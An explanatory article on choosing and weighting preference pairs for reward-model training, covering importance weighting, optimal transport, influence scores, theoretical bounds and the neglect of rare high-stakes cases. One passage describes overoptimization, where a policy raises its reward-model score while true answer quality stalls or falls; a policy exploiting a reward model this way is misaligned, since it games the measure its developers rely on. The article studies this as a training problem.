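# Distribution-Matching Methods for Choosing the Preference Data That Reward Models Train On

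## Reward models, preference data and the deployment distribution

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores how good an answer to a prompt is. AI developers use these scores to train chat assistants because people cannot judge every answer an assistant produces during training. The reward model learns to score answers from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a label recording which answer a person or another AI system preferred. These pairs come from whatever prompts, models and raters the developer had available. They usually differ from the deployment distribution, which is the mix of prompts, answers and people involved when the reward model or the finished assistant is in use. Distribution-matching methods try to reduce this difference by selecting the training pairs closest to the deployment distribution, or by giving those pairs more weight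 in training.

A reward model trained on well-chosen preference pairs should make fewer mistakes in use. But the situations that matter most for safety are rare in ordinary use, so a method that favours typical pairs may reduce their share of the training data. Choosing pairs also means choosing whose judgements the reward model learns, which makes it partly a decision about values.

### How preference pairs train an assistant

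Developers usually train and use reward models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting the reward model and optimising the policy, which is the language model that produces the answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the common recipe. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers. They sample two answers to each prompt from that model, ask a person to choose between them, and train the reward model on the choices. They then train the policy, which starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

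Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. It sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)),

and r is the score. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 3.2 and B a score of 2.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A 73 per cent of the time. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

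loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

The loss is about 0.31 if the rater chose A and about 1.31 if the rater chose B, and training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would have a loss of 0.69 on every pair, which is a useful baseline for judging results.

Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, therefore describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. It adds that the score represents whatever the raters were responding to in the sampled pairs. The ordinary loss is an average that weights every pair equally, so if casual chat makes up 80 per cent of the dataset, it supplies 80 per cent of the terms.

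In the last stage, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers normally subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point (a constant times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two). Ackermann and colleagues explain that this penalty keeps the policy's answers near the kind on which the reward model trained. Best-of-n sampling uses the same scores but avoids the computation of further training. The system draws several answers and returns the one with the highest score. Both procedures favour answers that the reward model overrates, so its errors do not simply average out.

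### What can differ between training and use

The most obvious way preference data can differ from deployment is in its prompts. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots' answers. On mathematics, science and coding pairs, the model's loss was 0.6631, against 0.69 for a model that gives both answers equal probability. This does not mean that the model was guessing, because the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The prompts were also not the only thing that had changed. The test labels came from qualified raters and from checks against known correct answers, while the training labels were site visitors' votes.

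The answers also change, and the developer causes this mismatch by updating the policy. The reward model was trained on answers from the initial fine-tuned model, and each update moves the policy's answers further from those. Ackermann and colleagues show that a reward model fitted to the initial answers is generally the best available fit for the policy's answers only at the first update. After that, even unlimited preference data on the initial model's answers does not close the gap. The visible symptom is overoptimization, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers stalls or falls.

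Casper and colleagues compiled what two developers reported about their raters in 2022. About half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and about half were between 25 and 34 years old. OpenAI had also selected raters for agreement with its own researchers. Anthropic hired a group that was 68 per cent white from a pool that was 82 per cent white. Neither group looks much like the users of a global product. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists culture, expertise, fatigue and the design of the rating interface among the influences on raters' judgements, and notes that some tasks have no single correct preference.

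Finally, the labelling rule itself can change, so that the same people must label the same pair differently. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* notes that existing feedback may become outdated when safety policies change. Its guideline for requests such as instructions for violent crime called for a brief apology and a statement of inability to comply, without excess verbosity. In August 2025, OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* described a new scheme for GPT-5, which rewards an informative refusal that offers safe alternatives. Given a terse refusal and a refusal followed by two paragraphs of safe suggestions, a rater following the earlier guideline would pick the first, while one following the later scheme would pick the second.

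### Why a new labelling rule is not covariate shift

Each labelled example consists of x, a prompt with two answers, and y, the label. A collection of these examples can be described by how often each x occurs, p(x), and how raters label it, p(y | x). Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then applied to cartoons. The images look different, but the correct labels for cats and dogs are the same. New prompts and drifting answers are also covariate shift, as long as raters would apply the same standard to them.

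A new labelling rule changes p(y | x), which is called concept shift. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, say that adapting to it is impossible without labelled examples from the new setting. Weighting can't reverse the label on the refusal pair, because it only multiplies the pair's loss by a non-negative number w. For any positive w, training still pushes the terse refusal's score above the other response's, and a larger w pushes harder. Setting w to zero only removes the pair's effect on training.

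A change of raters falls between covariate shift and a change in the labeling rule. If each preference pair included a record of who judged it, the rater would be part of x, and a surplus of young raters would be ordinary covariate shift that weights could correct. But the usual format has no field for the rater, so a change of raters can't be distinguished from a change in the rule.

Real datasets can differ in prompts, answer styles, raters and rules all at once. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one public preference dataset and tested them on others with the same broad aim, using three datasets for helpfulness and three for harmlessness. They were studying large models that learn from a smaller model's labels, but their figures also isolate the accuracy lost by changing datasets. Across four training methods, the average shortfall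 on unfamiliar datasets ran from 5.45 to 8.05 points of accuracy. Subtracting the part they attribute to the weaker labels leaves about 5.2 points, which a reward model trained on correct labels from the wrong dataset would also lose. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate how much of that loss comes from each difference between the datasets.

### Selecting, weighting and collecting

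A developer with a large pool of pairs and a particular use in mind can either select some pairs and discard the rest, or keep them all and multiply each pair's loss by its own weight. Selection is the special case of weighting in which every weight is 0 or 1. A pair with a weight of 0.1 still has a small effect on the reward model, while a discarded pair has none. However, a few pairs with very large weights can dominate the training.

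Unlike reweighting, collecting new pairs adds information that the pool never held. It is also slow and expensive, which is why Ackermann and colleagues reweight old labels instead. Developers who do collect new pairs may be better off not matching the deployment distribution exactly. Casper and colleagues recommend a distribution similar to deployment but with extra examples that are difficult for the reward model.

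For selection and weighting, someone has to answer the question "which pairs are closest to use?", and researchers have three main answers.

Importance weighting gives each training pair a weight equal to its probability in deployment divided by its probability in the training data. For example, a pair three times as common in deployment as in the training data gets a weight of three.

Optimal transport represents the pool of preference pairs and a sample of deployment data as two distributions of points in a feature space, then finds how to turn one into the other while moving the points the least total distance. Pairs that move only a short distance count as close to the deployment data.

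An influence score estimates how the loss on a sample of deployment data would change if one training pair had slightly more weight. By this measure, a pair is "close" to the deployment distribution if the extra weight would lower the loss, whether or not the pair resembles anything in the sample.

These definitions largely settle which mismatch each family can repair.

| What differs | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Influence scores | New pairs |
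|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Yes, if the pool covers them | Yes, if the pool covers them | Yes, if the pool covers them | Yes |
| Answers | Yes, if the pool covers them | Yes, if the sample holds current answers | Yes, if the sample holds current answers with labels | Yes |
| People | Only with a record of who judged | Partly, if the features reflect labels | Partly, if the intended users label the sample | Yes |
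| Labelling rule | No | Partly, if the features reflect labels | Partly, if the sample follows the new rule | Yes |

Some methods account for fewer differences between distributions than their general approach allows. In the version of importance weighting that Ackermann and colleagues use, the probabilities of the prompt and the label each appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel, so the weight corrects only for the answers. With optimal transport, the differences a method can detect depend heavily on the features it uses. *RoVRM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2024), which is presented as the first use of optimal transport to select preference data, represents each pair by the gradient of its training loss. Swapping the label on a pair reverses the direction of that gradient, so the distances depend on the labels. Distances between ordinary text embeddings of the prompt and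 the two answers would not change if the label were swapped.

Throughout the table, "partly" means that a method that sees labels can find and drop pairs that contradict the new rule, but cannot produce pairs that follow the rule if the pool contains none.

### The target set, and who fills it

Developers compare candidate pairs against a target set, a small sample that stands for deployment, because no developer has the deployment distribution itself. Ackermann and colleagues don't need a target set because they correct only for the policy's answers, and they can get the probability of any answer directly from the policy. Almost everyone else needs one, and someone has to choose its contents.

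The sets in published work are seldom random samples of use. Driss and colleagues used 3,000 Arena comparisons, curated for sophisticated, specialised prompts, and a separate set of 6,796 pairs from mathematics, science and coding. Wang and colleagues, who wanted a reward model for questions about images, compared text preference pairs with 5,000 pairs in which captions replaced the images. These choices are reasonable for the purpose, but they are based on the use the researchers had in mind rather than on logs of what users did.

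In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) drew training sets of 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's published helpfulness comparisons and flipped labels to introduce faults. To find labels that wrongly favoured long answers, they built a target set of 2,629 pairs in which the preferred answer was both helpful and short. To find labels that favoured flattery, they built another set of 171 pairs in which the preferred answer was helpful and objective. They say that the design of the target set determines what influence scores can be used for. A developer whose users want long explanations would presumably build a different set and flag different pairs.

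The developer also chooses what to measure on the target set. Driss and colleagues usually tuned their weights to lower the Bradley-Terry loss on that set, but in one experiment they tuned them to make the reward model rank chatbots in the same order as human votes did. The two goals can favour different weights even when the pool of training pairs is the same.

Even a properly drawn random sample can miss rare events. Something that happens once in 10,000 conversations has about a 74 per cent chance of being absent from a random target set of 3,000. If it is absent, comparing training pairs with the target set provides no direct basis for keeping pairs about it.

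The target set is therefore part of the reward's specification, much like the instructions to raters, and developers should document and version it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, gives the same advice for the rubrics, rules and thresholds behind a reward model.

### Optimal transport in other roles

Despite what their titles may suggest, several papers on preference learning use optimal transport for purposes other than choosing data. *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) uses it as a training loss that pushes the whole distribution of rewards for preferred answers above the distribution for rejected ones. *APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses it to set a margin inside the Bradley-Terry loss, so that the reward model must separate the scores of hard-to-distinguish answers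 by a larger amount. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Li, Huzhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it within each pair of answers to give more weight to the tokens (words or pieces of words) whose meaning the two answers share.

These methods all take the training pairs as given and change what the model learns from each one. None of them compares the pairs with a sample from deployment, so a developer could run any of them whether the pool was selected well or badly.

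## What theory says about training on data close to deployment

A developer wants a reward model with a low average loss in deployment but has labels only for the training pairs. Importance weighting uses an exact identity to rewrite the deployment average as a weighted average over training pairs. Most of the theory concerns what happens when a developer applies this identity to a limited number of pairs, with a model that may not be able to represent what raters want.

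### The importance-weighting identity

As before, x is a prompt with two answers and y is the label. Let f(x) be the reward model's average loss at x over the labels that raters would give. Then

deployment loss = Σ p_deploy(x) × f(x)

= Σ p_train(x) × [p_deploy(x) / p_train(x)] × f(x)

= training average of w(x) × loss(x, y), where w(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_train(x).

The only algebraic step, in the middle line, is to multiply and divide each term by p_train(x). The sum is then an average over training pairs, with each pair's loss multiplied by its importance weight. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) gives the same steps for continuous features, along with the two conditions they need.

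One condition is that only the distribution of inputs changes (covariate shift), so f(x) is the same function in the top line, which uses deployment labels, and the bottom line, which uses training labels. If the labelling rule also changes, the weighted average still estimates the loss under the old rule.

The other condition is coverage, meaning that anything that can occur in deployment must have some probability of occurring in training. If 5 per cent of deployment prompts are in a language that the training pool lacks, the weighted average describes only the other 95 per cent, because the pool has no pairs in the missing language to weight. Ackermann and colleagues point out that language models always meet this condition for answers, since their output layer gives every possible answer a probability above zero. But a dataset of ordinary size will still almost certainly lack an answer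 that has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing.

Developers rarely know the two probabilities, but they can estimate the ratio with a classifier. They mix equal numbers of training and deployment examples and train the classifier to tell them apart. If it gives an example a probability c of coming from deployment, the estimated weight is c / (1 − c). This method needs only prompts and answers from deployment, not preference labels.

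### When weighting changes what the model learns

Suppose a developer has 10,000 preference pairs, 90 per cent from casual chat and 10 per cent from coding, but deployment is split evenly between the two. Raters choose the longer of two answers 70 per cent of the time in chat and 20 per cent of the time in coding.

A reward model whose only parameter is a bonus b for the longer answer predicts that raters choose the longer answer with probability σ(b), whatever the prompt. Training sets that probability to the average in the data, which is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65. With importance weights, the average becomes 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45. So the unweighted model rewards length, while the weighted model slightly penalises it. The weighted model has the lower loss in deployment, although its prediction is wrong for both kinds of prompt.

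If the model has a separate bonus for each type, it learns 0.7 for chat and 0.2 for coding, regardless of the weights.

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proved the general version. As the number of examples grows, the best weights are the density ratios if the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true label probabilities. If some setting does, the best weights are all equal. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof that a correctly specified model needs no weighting. At any given x, the expected loss of a parameter setting exceeds that of the true setting by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predicted label probabilities, which is never negative. The true setting therefore has the lowest loss at every x, and so under every distribution of x.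 Weighting doesn't change which setting is best, and it makes the estimate noisier.

Shimodaira's theorem concerns very large samples and compares only ways of weighting. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2024) removed both limits. It proved that, for a broad class of correctly specified models and a large enough finite sample, no method beats ordinary unweighted training in the worst case by more than a constant factor. This holds even if the density ratios are unbounded. For misspecified models, the paper proved that weighted training is the best available method in certain worst cases, provided the ratios are bounded.

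Applying this theory requires knowing whether a reward model is well specified or misspecified. Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified. Ackermann and colleagues assume that reward models are misspecified, and treat overoptimization as covariate shift acting on such a model.

There is a good reason to side with Ackermann and colleagues here, and it applies to networks of any size. Suppose a prompt has three answers. Half the raters follow the Bradley-Terry model with scores of 8, 4 and 0, and the other half choose at random. Across all raters, the best answer beats the middle one 74 per cent of the time, the middle beats the worst 74 per cent of the time, and the best beats the worst 75 per cent of the time. But a single set of scores that fits the two 74 per cent figures predicts 89 per cent for best against worst. A reward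 model that gives each answer one score therefore cannot fit all three comparisons. Its best fit depends on how often each comparison appears in the data, and weighting changes how much each one counts. Only experiments can show how large this misfit is for real raters and whether correcting it helps more than the noise added by weighting hurts.

### What weighting costs in precision

The noise is easy to calculate for the chat and coding example. A chat pair gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.556 and a coding pair gets 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The effective sample size is

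(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The weights of the 9,000 chat pairs add up to 5,000, as do those of the 1,000 coding pairs, for a total of 10,000. The squared weights add up to about 2,778 for chat and 25,000 for coding. Dividing 10,000² by their sum, 27,778, gives 3,600. The weighted average is therefore roughly as precise as an average over 3,600 equally weighted pairs, so the correction reduces the effective size of the dataset by almost two thirds. A wrong label on a coding pair also now counts nine times as much as a wrong label on a chat pair.

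If deployment is split evenly between coding and non-coding pairs, and coding pairs make up a share s of the training data, the effective share of the training data is 4s(1 − s). This is 36 per cent when s is 10 per cent, and about 4 per cent, or 396 pairs out of 10,000, when s is 1 per cent.

Maia Polo and Vicente connected the effective share to prediction error. They started from an existing bound on the difference between a model's deployment error and its weighted training error, for losses between 0 and 1, and showed that the bound is proportional to one divided by the square root of the effective share. For a share of 0.36, the factor is 1.67. Ackermann and colleagues derived a bound for weighted reward models in which the corresponding factor is the largest weight, here 5. Both are worst-case bounds, and the gap between 1.67 and 5 for the same weights is a reason not to treat either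 as a forecast.

More detailed descriptions of the data can make the problem worse. Maia Polo and Vicente proved that adding features to the description of x can never raise the effective sample size that the two distributions imply. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) explains that some of the loss brings no benefit. Suppose deployment users type on their phones and make more spelling mistakes, which raters ignore. The weights will still vary with the number of mistakes, which adds variance without correcting anything, even if the developer knows the ratios exactly.

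They propose learning a compact representation of the inputs from the labelled training data, estimating the ratios within that representation, and then training the weighted model. If the representation keeps all the information relevant to the label, the guaranteed rate of improvement depends on its number of dimensions rather than the number of raw features. With 20 raw features, 2 learned dimensions and functions of moderate smoothness (an index of 2 in their formula), halving the bound takes about 4,000 times as much data in the raw space and 8 times as much in the compact one. Across six synthetic and real datasets, their method had the highest average accuracy of four variants. They studied yes-or-no classification under the logistic loss, which has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss. For preference pairs, however, the condition that the representation keeps all relevant information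 is hard to meet. If it drops something that raters respond to, pairs that look identical within it can have different label probabilities in training and deployment, and the identity no longer holds.

### Flattened and relative weights

Developers can also keep some of the bias in exchange for less noise. Shimodaira found that at moderate sample sizes the best weights lie between equal weights and full density ratios, and he chose among them with a criterion that estimates the expected loss.

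Flattened weights raise each ratio to a power η between 0, which makes every weight equal, and 1, which leaves the ratios unchanged. Relative weights replace the training probability in the denominator with a mixture of the training and deployment probabilities. If deployment makes up half of the mixture, no weight can exceed 2, however rare the example is in training. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses relative weights because plain ratios can grow without limit where training data are scarce. It defines α as deployment's share of the mixture, so weights are capped at 1/α. Ackermann and colleagues use α for the training share, so their α of 0.9 allows weights of up to 10.

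The table shows each option applied to the 10,000 pairs, along with the alternative of discarding chat pairs until the two types are equal in number.

| Scheme | Chat weight | Coding weight | Coding's share of the total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1 | 1 | 10% | 10,000 |
| Full importance weights | 0.556 | 5 | 50% | 3,600 |
| Flattened, power of 0.5 | 0.745 | 2.236 | 25% | 8,000 |
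| Relative, half-and-half mixture | 0.714 | 1.667 | 21% | about 8,900 |
| Balanced subset | 1 or 0 | 1 | 50% | 2,000 |

Flattening the weights by taking their square root recovers most of the lost precision but raises coding's share of the total weight only from 10 to 25 per cent. Discarding chat pairs raises that share to the full 50 per cent but leaves fewer effective pairs than weighting does.

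Weights on whole answers must be limited much more strongly than this. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small changes multiply. If an updated policy makes each token of two 200-token answers 2 per cent more likely, the weight for the pair is 1.02 to the power 400, or about 2,750. Ackermann and colleagues therefore combined relative weights with a flattening power of 0.001 in their language-model experiments. The largest possible weight is then 10 to the power 0.001, or about 1.002. Pairs that the new policy has made extremely unlikely can have their weights reduced by somewhat more than that, but the flattening removes most of the theoretical correction.

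### The Wasserstein distance and its bound

Density ratios don't account for how similar examples are. If the training pool has questions about Python 3.11 and deployment has questions about Python 3.12, the coverage condition fails, even though the old pairs are probably almost as good as new ones. Optimal transport handles this by measuring how far apart examples are.

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. In the running example, if all chat pairs are at one point and all coding pairs are at another, a distance of 2 away, then turning the 90/10 mix into the 50/50 mix means moving 0.4 of the probability a distance of 2. The Wasserstein distance is therefore 0.8. With many points there are many possible transport plans, and the Wasserstein distance is calculated from the one with the smallest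 average distance.

A bound on the loss follows in a few steps. Suppose the average loss f changes by at most K for each unit of distance between examples, so that |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ K × distance(x, x′). A transport plan matches training examples x with deployment examples x′. Under any such plan,

deployment loss − training loss = average of [f(x′) − f(x)] ≤ K × average distance from x to x′.

This is true of every plan, so it is true of the cheapest one, whose average distance is the Wasserstein distance. Therefore

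deployment loss ≤ training loss + K × Wasserstein distance.

If the reward model has an average loss of 0.4 on chat and 0.6 on coding, its training loss is 0.42 and its deployment loss is 0.50. The loss changes by 0.2 over a distance of 2, so K is 0.1. The bound on the gap is therefore 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, which in this case equals the actual gap.

Like the importance-weighting identity, the bound is valid only if raters label the same x in the same way in both settings. Because f includes the raters' behaviour, the bound also requires nearby pairs to have similar label probabilities. Two medical questions that differ by one word can be close together in a text embedding but call for opposite answers, which makes K very large.

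To allow for changed labels, one can include the label in the description of each example and assign a distance to flipping it, but this makes the constant K larger. Flipping the label on a pair whose scores differ by m changes the Bradley-Terry loss by exactly m, so if score differences reach 10 and a flip counts as one unit of distance, K must be at least 10. A total distance of 0.8 then allows a gap of 8, which is useless because a model that scores every answer equally has a loss of only 0.69.

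K is hard to calculate for a large network, so the bound is more useful as an explanation of why close data should help than as a guarantee for a particular reward model. The bound also leaves out sample size. Picking only the closest pairs shrinks the distance, but a model trained on fewer pairs has more sampling error. Because the bound concerns an average, a case that makes up one ten-thousandth of deployment barely affects the distance, however much harm it can do.

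### A bound for the whole RLHF process

The results so far concern the reward model's loss on pairs, but developers ultimately care about the policy trained against its scores. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and bounds the difference between how well a trained policy appears to do in evaluation and how well it does under the true reward, after subtracting the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

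The bound is the sum of three errors. Sampling error comes from evaluating on a finite number of prompts and answers. Clipping error arises because developers limit extreme values when they estimate the penalty. Reward shift error, the part that depends on preference data, comes from using the reward model on prompts and answers unlike those it was trained on.

To bound the reward shift error, let e be the learned reward minus the true reward for a given prompt and answer. The penalty is the same under both rewards and cancels, leaving the average of e in deployment. The importance-weighting identity turns this into a training average of w × e, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality splits the product:

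|average error in deployment| ≤ √(training average of w²) × √(training average of e²).

Tang and colleagues call the factor containing the weights the coverage coefficient, C. It equals one divided by the square root of the effective share of the data, so it is again 1.67 in the running example. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution is 0.1, the shift can contribute at most 0.167 to the gap.

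They also show that C is no larger than the product of a coefficient for prompts and a coefficient for answers. Separating the two helps with diagnosis, because a shortage of coding prompts needs a different fix from a policy that has drifted from its starting point. However, the coefficient for answers is taken at the worst prompt, so a single prompt on which the policy has changed completely can make it very large.

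Tang and colleagues conclude that more relevant preference data can reduce the reward model's error on its training distribution, and that data closer to the policy's current outputs can reduce C. In the running example, replacing 1,000 chat pairs with coding pairs lowers C from 1.67 to 1.25. Replacing another 1,000 lowers it to 1.09, so the early replacements bring most of the benefit.

Those figures assume that the reward model's training error stays the same, which it may not if coding pairs are harder to learn. Matching deployment exactly lowers C to its minimum of 1 but may not give the lowest bound, because the bound depends on the product of the two factors. Tang and colleagues give a formula for the number of answers to sample per prompt (four, if processing a prompt costs eight times as much as generating an answer), but state that their analysis yields no such rule for the number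 of preference labels to buy. A developer also could not calculate the bound directly, because measuring e requires the true reward and raters supply only choices between answers. The theory also treats the true reward as a single fixed function, so it does not cover a new labelling rule or a new group of raters.

### Weights in networks that fit all their data

A well-known objection to applying this theory to neural networks is that large networks can often fit every training example. If a model makes no training errors, weighting the examples differently can't trade one error against another.

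Under the Bradley-Terry loss, weighting a preference pair matters less as training widens its margin. When the preferred answer leads by a wide margin m, the loss is approximately e^(−m). Multiplying it by a weight w gives e^(−(m − ln w)), which is the loss of an unweighted pair whose margin is smaller by ln w. A weight of 5 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by about 1.6. This is a large change when margins are around 2, but a very small one once training has pushed them to 100. For linear models on perfectly separable data, Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent eventually settles on the boundary with the widest margin, whose position depends on where the examples are and not on their weights.

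Byrd and Lipton tested whether practical networks behave the same way in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018). They trained image classifiers on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs for 1,000 passes through the data, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs, but by the end there was no clear relationship. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82 per cent of test labels on average, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78 per cent). Flipping 5 per cent of the training labels did not restore the effect, since the network could fit the wrong labels too.

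They found some exceptions. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters and so keeps margins from growing indefinitely, preserved part of the effect of weighting. Batch normalisation did too, for reasons they could not identify, but dropout did not. Removing examples of one class changed the predictions noticeably, even though down-weighting that class did not. The objection therefore applies less to methods that discard pairs than to methods that keep every pair and change its weight.

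The length of training also matters. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT on pairs of sentences, the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to stabilize. BERT was usually fine-tuned for three or four passes.

Later work mostly accepts the finding about the end of training and studies what happens before it. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) analysed linear models on separable data and found that importance weights affect how fast training converges. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that over a finite number of training steps, the weights affect the bound on deployment error through the margin and the balance between the training and deployment distributions.

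Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) give the most concrete account in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples of each of two common classes and 10 of each of two rare ones. Without loss weights, the network learned to tell the common classes apart by step 40, common from rare by step 150, and the two rare classes apart only at step 183. With loss weights, it learned all these distinctions together, by about step 70. In a simplified linear model, they proved that unweighted training takes longer to learn rare features by a factor of roughly the square root of the imbalance ratio. Suitable weights remove most of that delay, and both versions eventually reach the same solution.

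The objection is therefore strongest for a reward model trained until it fits every label. If developers stop training earlier, the weights should still have an effect. They also still matter when two raters give opposite verdicts on the same pair, because no model can fit both labels and the weights influence the compromise between them. The network could memorise Byrd and Lipton's flipped labels because they were on distinct images.

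Direct evidence from reward models is limited but favourable. Driss and colleagues trained a reward model of about half a billion parameters on Arena comparisons and used 100 separate examples to decide when to stop training. With learned weights, its loss on unseen mathematics, science and coding pairs was 15 per cent lower than with equal weights, so weights can make a difference to a reward model under early stopping. However, these weights were tuned on the target set and were not density ratios, so some of the gain may come from giving less weight to badly labelled pairs rather than from matching the deployment distribution. Ackermann and colleagues used density ratios and their policies improved, but their weights were capped at about 1.002, so their experiments are a weak test of whether the effect of full importance weights would last through long training.

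## What matching does to rare high-stakes cases

The bounds on deployment loss all concern average loss, which reveals little about loss on very rare events. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is a high-stakes case, such as a person asking whether two medicines are safe together when the combination would kill them. A developer draws 20,000 preference pairs at random from deployment, which is as good a match as any method could achieve. The sample holds two such cases on average, and the chance that it holds none is 0.9999 to the power 20,000, or 13.5 per cent.

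The expected harm from a type of case is its frequency times the chance of a mistake times the severity of the mistake. Suppose one pair in 10,000 is high-stakes, a mistake on it does 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, and the reward model errs equally often on both kinds. The rare pairs then account for about half the expected harm (0.0001 × 10,000 = 1 unit, against 0.9999 units from everything else) but only one ten-thousandth of the matched sample. The reward model will probably do worse on cases it has hardly seen, which raises their share of the harm further. If it errs on 30 per cent of ordinary pairs and 50 per cent of rare ones, the rare ones account for just over 62 per cent of the harm. A selection method that favours typical pairs can include even fewer rare ones than matching does.

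### Absent, outvoted or untested

If the rare case is absent from the training data, the coverage condition fails, and no weighting scheme can help because there is no pair to weight. The reward model will still score an answer about the lethal combination, but only by extrapolating from other pairs. If raters preferred confident, detailed answers in those pairs, a confident, detailed wrong answer may well score highly.

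Rare cases can also be present in the data and still have almost no effect on the reward model. Suppose the model's only parameter is a bonus for helping over refusing, and raters prefer help in 90 per cent of ordinary pairs and refusal in every dangerous one. If dangerous pairs appear at their natural frequency of 1 in 10,000, the model learns that raters prefer help with probability 0.9999 × 0.9, or 89.991 per cent. Without any dangerous pairs, it would have learned 90 per cent.

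Real reward models have far more parameters, but they still predict minority preferences poorly. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni et al., 2026) tested reward models on DSP, a benchmark in which users favour different styles of answer. A model trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss picked the preferred answer in 78.8 per cent of pairs from the majority and 31.5 per cent of pairs from the minorities. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so the model was evidently applying the majority's taste to people who had the opposite one. These minority preferences concerned taste rather than danger, and were far more common than one in 10,000.

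Finally, the case may be missing from the target set, so that no test reveals the problem. A random training sample of 20,000 pairs and a separate random target set of 3,000 have a 10 per cent chance of both missing the case. Including one or two cases in the target set barely helps, because measuring the reward model's error rate on dangerous cases to within ten percentage points takes about 100 of them, and finding that many takes about a million random conversations.

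### Putting cost into the objective

One reply is that matching is not to blame for any of this. Minimising the average loss treats all mistakes as equally costly, and a developer who disagrees should change the objective. If c(x) is the cost of a mistake on pair x, the importance-weighting identity becomes

cost-weighted deployment loss = training average of c(x) × w(x) × loss(x, y).

The developer still matches a distribution, but each case now appears in it in proportion to its frequency times how serious an error on it would be. In the example, dangerous cases would make up half of a target set drawn this way. Optimal transport and influence scores could use the same target set.

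The reply is correct about the objective, but it doesn't solve the shortage of data. If the developer multiplies the loss on the two dangerous pairs in the matched sample by 10,000, the effective sample size falls from 20,000 to 8. Half the objective then depends on two labels, and a mistake on either one could reverse a quarter of the objective.

Statisticians who estimate the chance of rare failures face a similar problem, and they address it by sampling from a different distribution. Let p(x) be how often a case occurs and c(x) the harm it does, so that the expected harm is H = Σ p(x) × c(x). If the cases are drawn from another distribution q(x), each result needs an importance weight of p(x) / q(x), so each draw contributes p(x) × c(x) / q(x). Setting q(x) = p(x) × c(x) / H makes every draw contribute exactly H, so the estimate has no noise. Nobody can use this q exactly, because it requires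 knowing H in advance, but samplers can aim to draw cases in proportion to frequency times harm.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, proved a version of this result for systems that fail only some of the time in a given situation. When all failures are equally serious, the best distribution samples each situation in proportion to its frequency times the square root of its chance of failure. When some failures are more serious than others, this is also multiplied by their seriousness. They tested the idea on a simulated humanoid that, after 300,000 episodes of training, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Since falls were too rare to learn from directly, they trained a predictor of failure on earlier, clumsier versions of the same agent. Using the predictor to choose starting positions, they found a fall in about 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing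 needed. In a driving simulator, they found crashes in 198 times fewer. The coverage condition still applies, so the estimated failure rate is unbiased only if the new distribution can reach every situation in which the agent might fail.

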